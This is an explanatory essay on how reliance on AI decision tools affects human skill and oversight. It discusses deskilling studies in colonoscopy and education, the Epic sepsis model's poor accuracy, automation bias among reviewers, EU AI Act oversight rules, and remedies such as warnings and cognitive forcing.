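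Over-reliance on AI may build up over time. Liu and colleagues suggest that each shortcut makes unaided work feel slower, which makes the next shortcut more attractive. Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" for a similar spiral, in which students who delegate their thinking become less able to work without the tool. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that people may learn to trust AI on tasks it does well, such as coding, and then trust it on tasks where it is less reliable. In the same interview, Nave called a gradual loss of the ability to judge and think deeply a "major concern". These are hypotheses about long-term effects, and the experiments behind them lasted only minutes.

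Within a single session, pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers. Since the habit of checking returned so quickly, it had probably gone unused rather than been destroyed. But many users, such as recruiters, rarely get that kind of feedback.

A direct test would take a year or more. An employer could give a tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff and make the rest wait. At the end, researchers would plant errors in everyone's work without warning, some in the output of an unfamiliar tool and some in documents written by colleagues, and count how many each group caught. They would then tell everyone that there were errors and let them look again. If the tool's users caught fewer errors than the other group at first but just as many once told to look, they would have lost the habit of checking but kept the skill. If they still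 caught fewer, they may have lost some of the skill too.

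## Deskilling and the failure to acquire skill

If a clerk still misses a tool's errors after her manager has told her to look for them, she probably lacks the skill to find them. She may have lost the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling, or never acquired it because a tool did the work from the start, which is called never-skilling. People can also learn a tool's mistakes, believing them to be correct. Some of the medical students studied by Vicente and colleagues seem to have done this, since they kept making the AI's errors after they no longer had its help.

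Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning a wrong rule can look the same in a test but need different remedies. Suppose three radiologists each read 80 of 100 scans correctly without their AI tool. Ines read 90 correctly before the hospital bought the tool, so she has lost some skill, and unaided practice may restore it. Tomas trained with the tool and has never read more than 80 correctly, so he needs the training he missed. Wei also trained with the tool, and 15 of her 20 errors are ones that it makes too. She has learned a wrong rule, which more practice with the same tool would reinforce. If the hospital graded the test against the tool's answers, it would mark those 15 errors as correct.

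### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how automation causes deskilling is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It describes industrial plants where machines ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over. Designers who thought people were unreliable automated as much as they could, which left the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

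Watching a machine gives an operator no practice in controlling it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. After monitoring for long enough, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average when they are out of practice.

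Knowledge suffers too. People retrieve it more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that they develop a working understanding of a plant only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't replace that. Four decades before chatbots, she also described the problem of never-skilling. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

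Unlike an automated plant, a decision tool leaves every final decision to a person. But a clerk who accepts the tool's answer on each routine application gets no more practice than if a machine had processed it. Suppose she handles 1,000 applications a year, 950 routine and 50 difficult, and decides 95% of the routine ones and 70% of the difficult ones correctly. Her overall accuracy is about 94%. If she leaves the routine ones to a tool and decides only the difficult ones, which the tool cannot settle, her accuracy is 70%, even though she has lost no skill. A test for deskilling should therefore compare her accuracy on the same kind of case before and after she starts using the tool. If lack of practice lowers her accuracy on difficult applications from 70% to 60%, she makes five more wrong decisions a year.

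The argument depends on routine cases preparing people for difficult ones. If the two need different skills, a tool that frees up time for difficult cases could make its users better at handling them.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

Colonoscopy offers a good test of whether AI deskills experts. The doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, which can become cancer. An AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen, and researchers can see what doctors find when the tool is off.

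*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on. The 19 doctors who performed the examinations had 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

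Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The endoscopists' unaided detection did not change significantly.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| **Endoscopists** | 19, each with more than 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6 with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies, 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
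| **Colonoscopies** | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, of which 3,274 unaided |
| **What counted as a find** | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| **Timing of the later unaided test** | While doctors still used the tool on other days | After the tool's removal |
| **Unaided detection, before and after** | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
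| **Planned size** | No calculation | Enough for an 87% chance of detecting a 5-point rise |

Neither study had a comparison group of endoscopists who never used the tool, so other changes over time could explain the results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres in the Polish study take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Doctors who were busier or saw different patients might have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors had hurried.

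The results of colonoscopies with AI are another reason for caution about blaming skill loss. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these procedures, compared with 28.4% before the tool was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. A review of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If skill loss alone explains the lower rate, it cancelled out that benefit within three months. A change in patients or workload would be a simpler explanation for low detection both with and without the tool.

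The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. Pedersen and colleagues compared the odds of a find before and after, and for the experienced endoscopists the ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. A ratio of 0.76 would mean their detection rate fell from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish interval was 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are consistent with a ratio between 0.76 and 0.89, which would mean a loss of roughly two to five percentage points. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of finds.

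That difference matters if doctors mainly lose the ability to spot very small growths. The Polish study would detect such a loss, but the Norwegian one would miss it because it excluded polyps under 5 mm. The harm to patients might also be limited. In Poland, the rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. But these rates are based on only about 50 and 40 growths, too few to rule out a change.

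The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who don't rely on a tool lose little skill by using it. In the inexperienced group, detection did rise, from 31.9% to 39.5%, while the tool was on. After its removal the rate was 36.3%, but most of this apparent gain over the starting rate disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. These doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

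Both results could be right if the effect is temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. A doctor used to waiting for the tool's marks may keep waiting the day after it is switched off, but search properly again after months without it. The Polish decline would then be a lapse in the habit of looking. Budzyń and colleagues describe it in similar terms, as doctors becoming less motivated, focused and responsible without AI. Neither study can separate habit from skill, because nobody retested the doctors after asking them to make a special effort.

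A Japanese team led by Okumura tracked over 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial on that study, reports no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start improved, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial points out that Okumura's team included the tool's developers. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may change over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

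Sánchez calls the Polish finding a "signal" that needs confirmation, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. Budzyń and colleagues present their work as a source of hypotheses. The finding is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that AI makes experienced doctors less skilled.

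### How fast do unused skills fade?

Lack of practice is an especially poor explanation for the Polish decline. The doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than before. A reduction that small is unlikely to have undone decades of experience in three months.

Longer disuse more clearly damages skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team looked at accountants who had relied for more than ten years on automated software that did not use AI. When the software was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study shows that professionals can lose ordinary skills, but not how many years it takes.

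New knowledge can fade much sooner. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes tested students straight after a learning session and again a week later. Scores fell over the week whether or not the students had used AI. A newly learned skill may therefore fade at a very different rate from one practised for 28 years.

Aviation is the usual example of experts losing a skill to automation. Replying to letters about their study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and colleagues cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. This supports Bainbridge's claim about physical skills, which depend on timing and fine control. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a radiologist or a loan officer would lose the ability to judge a case.

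Regular practice is the obvious protection. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly advises pilots to switch off the autopilot regularly and fly manually, according to IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods when doctors work with the AI off, and keeping separate records of how they perform with and without it.

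Practice on simulators is a limited remedy because they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. She also saw that operators need more training as automation improves, because a plant that almost never fails gives them little practice on the job.

### Learning while a tool does the work

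Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a surgeon, think a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn the skill, but one who never learned it may not. In an essay summarised by IT之家, they explain that trainees used to struggle to list the possible causes of a patient's symptoms, and learned from the ones they left out. Now a medical chatbot can give them a nearly perfect list at once. In *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, the physician Rachael Bedard also writes that AI improves her own work but may be harming her students.

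In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 school pupils, those with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than others on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot acted as a guided tutor avoided this loss. The difference suggests that the harm came from how the first chatbot helped, and that AI assistance need not reduce learning.

A trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found a similar loss among adults. Fifty-two software engineers were given a coding task that used a programming library new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Scientific American reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that the AI group did not finish significantly faster, and that the engineers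 who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

Because the researchers assigned the AI at random, it probably caused the average loss. The evidence on delegation is weaker because engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who delegated may have been less interested or less able to begin with. The quiz also tested learning from only one task. An engineer who knows less about a library after one session might catch up in the next, so the trial shows how never-skilling could begin, but not that it happens over a career.

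*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates how little people may take in of the work they do with AI. Right after handing in a program, 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. In a later test, 4% of the first group and 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line. Some of the difference may reflect time spent on the work, since on one of the tasks the students without AI worked almost twice as long (11.4 minutes against 5.9).

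A learner's good results with a tool are therefore weak evidence of their own skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same with logic puzzles, where people's scores while using AI overstated how well they later did alone. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so the slower solvers may have been more likely to do so.

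### Novices who learned more with AI

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that, of the 211 participants, students with access to an AI assistant during the learning session did better on the test that followed without it. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of it remained a week later. Students who had asked the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had it.

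Cheating may account for part of the gain. Students who had learned with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted breaking them, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. When they left out only those a supervisor had caught, it fell to 0.24. The students who confessed may differ from the rest in other ways, so neither figure is a reliable correction for cheating, but the gain was positive in both cases.

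These trials may have reached different results because the AI replaced different parts of the learner's work. Learners miss the practice when an assistant writes the code or solves the problem for them. An assistant that explains a difficult passage may replace only a search through a textbook, leaving the learner to do the thinking. The results for the guided tutor in Bastani and colleagues' experiment support this view, as do the differences between users in the other two trials.

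Detection tools may even train people to look more carefully. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists at a Polish centre, three trained with AI and three without, on the first 1,000 colonoscopies each performed unaided after training. Those trained with AI found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others, and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that even false alarms helped, because trainees had to examine each marked spot and decide whether it mattered.

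With 6,000 patients, the difference in detection is very unlikely to be due to which patients each group happened to see. But only three people trained with AI, and trainees vary widely. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. One especially careful doctor in the AI group or a better mentor could account for much of the gap. The study shows that people can train with AI and become good at working without it, but it had too few trainees to show that AI made them better.

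### When a lost skill is no loss

Some skills are lost and never needed again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they did not know how to open a patient's abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need that skill, because surgeons can treat many of those complications without open surgery.

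The younger surgeons fit the definition of never-skilling above, but Chehade thinks little harm came of it. The definition doesn't require that anyone be worse off. His worry was still reasonable at the time, because a patient who needed open surgery before the new methods improved would have been in danger with a surgeon who could not perform it. The new methods also handle "many" complications rather than all of them, so some surgeons still have to know how to open an abdomen.

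Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to search every frame for adenomas might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the tool is absent, working poorly or misleading. Asking whether those abilities are preserved is a better test than asking whether a skill has declined, but it covers two different dangers.

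When a tool stops working, everyone can see it. A driver whose satellite navigation fails can pull over and ask for directions, so losing the ability to read a map usually does little harm. A pilot can't stop in mid-air and needs manual flying skills immediately. Where there is time to call for help, a profession can rely on a few specialists who stay in practice, but Bainbridge warns that this fails if the supervisor the operator calls hasn't been practising either.

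If a tool gives wrong answers while appearing to work, nobody will know to call a specialist unless the tool's users have the skill to detect the failure. A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases a year, and its tool is unavailable for 100 of them and wrong in 2% of the rest. Doctors who have kept their skills decide 90% of cases correctly without the tool and catch 60% of its errors. Doctors who have lost their skills decide 70% correctly and catch 20%. For simplicity, neither group overrules a correct output.

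| | Wrong decisions, tool wrong in 2% of cases | Wrong decisions, tool wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tool used by doctors who kept their skills | 89 | 802 |
| Tool used by doctors who lost their skills | 188 | 1,614 |
| No tool, doctors who kept their skills | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In a normal year, deskilling adds 99 wrong decisions, 79 of them while the tool seems to be working and 20 while it is unavailable. The hospital would have trouble noticing, because its deskilled doctors still make far fewer mistakes with the tool than skilled doctors used to make without it.

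If a faulty update then raises the tool's error rate to 20%, doctors who kept their skills still do better with the tool than without it, but those who lost them make 1,614 wrong decisions. The hospital now depends on a tool that performs worse than its doctors once did. Switching it off wouldn't solve the problem, because the doctors who lost their skills would make 3,000 wrong decisions on their own.

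People who rely on an AI tool may lack the skills they need to check its work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers who had used AI did particularly badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code. Detecting errors may still require less skill than doing the whole job, just as someone who could not plan a route may notice that the directions lead into a lake. Users might therefore let some skills go and practise mainly the ones that expose the tool's mistakes.

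## Whether human review corrects a biased tool

Reviewers who still have the skill to spot a tool's mistakes may nevertheless fail to correct its bias. The argument that they will correct it has five premises:

1. The tool's fault is visible in single cases.
2. The reviewer looks at the evidence in those cases.
3. The reviewer judges those cases better than the tool does.
4. The reviewer is free to overrule the tool.
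5. All of this stays true over years of use.

All five premises may hold for a loan clerk whose tool has misread a payslip. She opens the file, sees the right figure and corrects the decision. If any of the first four premises fails, the tool's error reaches the applicant, and if the fifth fails, a review that works now will stop working later. Data bias is most likely to make the first premise fail, because the bias can be a pattern across thousands of cases that each look reasonable.

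### A sepsis model that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a severe response to an infection that can make organs fail. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an independent check on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre:

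| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| **Total** | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis that their doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

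Overall, the model was wrong in 20% of hospitalisations. A model that never raised an alert would have been wrong in only 7%, but it would have missed every case of sepsis. The share e counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, so it is a poor guide when one does much more harm than the other.

Researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found 0.65.

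In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blames the tool's inaccuracy on its labels. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Such a label is a proxy, like using cost to stand in for illness, and it left out the cases clinicians missed, where they most needed help.

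Seven of every eight alerts were false alarms, so staff could hardly overlook them. The misses produced no alert, and once the illness is obvious, a doctor treating the patient has little reason to look up what the model predicted.

Even a doctor who kept count of the cases a model caught would be slow to learn how well it performs. Suppose she expects the model to catch two thirds of sepsis cases, when it really catches one third. She treats six such patients in a year, and the model catches two. A model that catches two thirds on average would catch two or fewer of six about 10% of the time, so she can suspect a problem but can't be sure. A hospital that pools 2,552 cases can be almost certain that the model catches fewer than two thirds.

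Sánchez similarly argues that staff at the bedside can recognise an output that plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but that routine use did not reveal how badly the sepsis model performed across all patients. The first premise therefore holds for a misread payslip or an absurd dose, but not for a high miss rate or a bias like that of the cost-based tool.

### Looking, judging and overruling

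Human reviewers can miss even errors that are easy to see. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes police in London who monitored a live facial recognition system and judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. Comparing two faces requires no training in statistics, so these officers either looked too briefly or trusted the software over their own judgment. Earlier evidence on complacency and automation bias suggests that both happen.

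The third premise is about the cases the tool gets wrong, so whether a reviewer does better than the tool on average doesn't determine whether the premise holds. Barot describes a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. The clinicians did about equally well with and without a program's recommendations, and worse than the program alone either way. When the program's recommendation differed from an expert panel's choice, clinicians had some ability to judge the case themselves, but those who saw the recommendation did worse than those who did not.

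American judges often overrule risk scores, but according to Green they usually do so in harmful ways. In several jurisdictions, judges have frequently detained defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. A judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out, so a single departure doesn't prove bias. A consistent difference by race is harder to explain that way, and it means that human review can add bias to a tool's output.

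Some reviewers do better. Green cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. The Danish recruiters also reduced the gender imbalance in their tool's suggestions. Both groups probably had information about the people concerned that their tools' output did not contain. A reviewer who sees only a score and the data behind it has less information for catching errors.

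Most reviewers in high-stakes settings have the formal authority to overrule a tool, but using it may be risky for them. Barot points out that if the algorithm takes the blame for decisions that follow it, employees have a reason to accept its recommendations. Let p be a clerk's estimate of the chance that the tool is wrong, A the blame she expects for following a wrong output, and B the blame for a mistaken override. If she wants to avoid blame, she will overrule the tool only when

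p × A > (1 − p) × B.

If B is three times A, she needs to be more than 75% sure that the tool is wrong before she overrides it, although 50% would be enough if she only wanted to answer a yes-or-no question accurately. She will therefore accept an output that she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. Training her to spot errors would not change this threshold, but making the blame equal would. Time pressure has a similar effect. Barot reports that people with very little time to decide stay close to the algorithm's suggestion.

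The fifth premise is the least tested. Users can lose the habit of checking within a session, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experts lose skill over months. Institutions may also be slow to act on a fault once someone has found it. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Some may have had good reasons to keep it, since the original's AUC in that study ranged from 0.65 at one hospital system to 0.84 at another. A hospital would need to check its own records to know how well the model performs there.

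### What EU law asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act, available on the European Commission's site, addresses several of these premises. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk tools to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a tool's limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the tool. Article 26 requires the organisation using the tool to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

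The law goes further for tools that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently catches 40% of false matches, together they will catch 64%. They will catch fewer if both defer to the software, because they will tend to miss the same errors. The rule also has an exception for policing, where the London and Detroit mistakes occurred, and for migration, border control and asylum. In these fields, the second check isn't required if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

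Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they find nothing in its legislative history to explain why. They mainly object that the Act makes the supplier responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, while the bias arises where people use the tool. A supplier can put a notice on the screen but can't give a clerk more time for each file. Article 26 partly fills this gap, although it doesn't mention automation bias.

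Enforcement will also be difficult. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator needs to know what the right decision was, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that nobody can establish this for many decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but needs an experiment to find out whether anyone will press it in time. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both suppliers and users accountable.

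None of this has been tested in practice in Europe. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a change to the Act that year postponed them to December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

### The case against oversight rules, and a reply

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and others stress that officials must keep their discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, but none of these defines the term. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. He adds that the policies also cause harm by making faulty tools look safe and shifting blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff.

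One of his examples is a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they kept their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm sentences judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, and the court offered no evidence that judges could tell which ones should change.

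Green also criticises guidance from European and British data protection authorities, which warns that if officials agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as fully automated. The override condition supports his criticism, since officials who often overrule a very accurate tool must introduce more errors than they correct. A regulator who treats frequent disagreement as a sign of real oversight would therefore encourage officials to make worse decisions when they have a good tool. Regulators could better judge oversight by the share of planted errors that officials catch.

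He proposes that agencies justify each tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. A hospital could similarly run a sepsis model on its own patients for a few months before switching on the alerts. This would test the tool directly, without relying on busy staff to discover its faults.

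Defenders of human review can accept all this evidence and still want a person to decide, because review also supports accountability and appeals. Green himself says automated decisions threaten due process, since people often get no notice and no real chance to challenge them. Appeals also make the third premise more plausible, because an applicant can give the official something the tool never had, such as a missing payslip.

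But an appeal corrects only the errors that people contest. If a lender wrongly refuses 200 people, 10% of them appeal and officials correct 80% of those cases, 16 people get their loans and 184 do not. Green makes the same point about the right to human intervention, which relies on people to seek help after a decision has already harmed them. Many lack the means or the knowledge to do so. Some never learn that there was a decision, such as the Black patients whom the cost-based tool ranked too low for extra care.

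Accountability is therefore a good reason to keep a responsible person and a working appeal process, but neither can replace testing the tool. A clerk who has three minutes per file can answer for misreading a payslip, but the manager who chose the tool should answer for a fault that is visible only across thousands of files.

### Correcting the tool

Remedies that lower e act on every case, whether or not anyone is paying attention. For example, changing the label removed most of the measured bias in the cost-based tool. Epic's revised sepsis model is another example, although Epic changed the type of model as well as its data and fitted it to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site.

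The new model still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. That is roughly three to seven false alarms for every true one, down from six to thirteen. Fewer false alarms may also improve staff decisions, because staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones.

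The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its cases. A tool that passes an audit at one hospital, or for one group of patients within a hospital, may therefore need a separate audit for another. An audit by group lowers e only if someone then retrains the tool or sends the affected cases elsewhere.

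A tool's accuracy is hard to audit for small groups. If 128 patients from a minority had sepsis and the tool missed 67% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. Many hospitals would have far fewer such patients and would need to pool their records.

### Making reviewers more sceptical

Other remedies try to lower f, the share of the tool's errors that reach the final decision. They may also raise r, because a person who becomes more suspicious of wrong outputs may become more suspicious of right ones too. Such a remedy reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if

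e × (fall in f) > (1 − e) × (rise in r).

Suppose a new procedure cuts f from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises r from 0.01 to 0.03. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, the share of wrong decisions falls from 12.8% to 10.4%. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the share rises from about 4% to about 5%. The share stays the same when the tool's error rate is about 9%, so an organisation that introduces the procedure for a poor tool should reconsider it when the tool improves.

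Asking people to decide before they see the advice is one such procedure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with designs that made people wait for the advice or click to see it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Staff who dislike a procedure may get round it, for instance by entering a careless first answer just to see the tool's.

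Warnings require fewer resources. Vicente and Matute tested them in a 2026 study, using the invented disease from their earlier experiments, in which a simulated AI always mislabelled one type of sample and participants later worked without it. The study's first experiment had 175 students, and the other two had 198 and 243 people recruited online.

| What participants read beforehand | Errors on the critical samples with the AI | Errors after its removal |
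|---|---|---|
| First experiment: 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
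| Third experiment: same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, only the group that read a warning stressing the AI's 20% error rate did significantly better than the group that read nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. The warned group also did better than the group that read a statement stressing the equivalent 80% accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance. Every group made errors on only 1% to 2% of the samples that the AI labelled correctly, so the warning did not noticeably raise r. However, the task was easy, which gave participants little reason to doubt correct labels. A warning might raise r more in a harder task.

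The third experiment repeated the second and got a weaker result. While the AI was running, people who had been warned made nearly as many errors as people who hadn't, and about eight times as many as people who worked alone. After the AI was removed, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over. That is plausible, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not statistically significant.

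Participants' own estimates help explain why warnings have so little effect. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong 17% of the time. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated 22% on average, which was closer than either of the other groups' estimates, yet they copied its mistakes most often. A user who knows how often a tool is wrong still doesn't know which outputs to doubt. None of the warnings mentioned the type of sample that the AI got wrong. A warning based on an audit by group could include that detail, so that clerks would know, for example, that the credit tool is least reliable for the self-employed.

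An even more specific remedy is to attach a signal to each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw a note on how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a red, amber or green light and based on the average verdict of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians without these aids (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

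The researchers call this a nudge, but the light also gave physicians new evidence, in effect a second opinion from three other models. The light may work less well on errors a tool makes on its own. People planted the errors in this trial, and a model can probably recognise a mistake planted in another model's advice more easily than one it would make itself. If all four models learned the same bias from similar training data, the light would be green when a physician needed a warning. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much f fell or whether r rose.

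In a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who took a test of unconscious associations before screening résumés were 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the usual stereotypes. This shift helps when the tool favours White candidates for high-status jobs, but if the tool is biased against them, it would add to that bias. A prompt like this, which pushes people in one direction, is useful only if someone has already measured which way the tool is biased.

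### Do explanations help?

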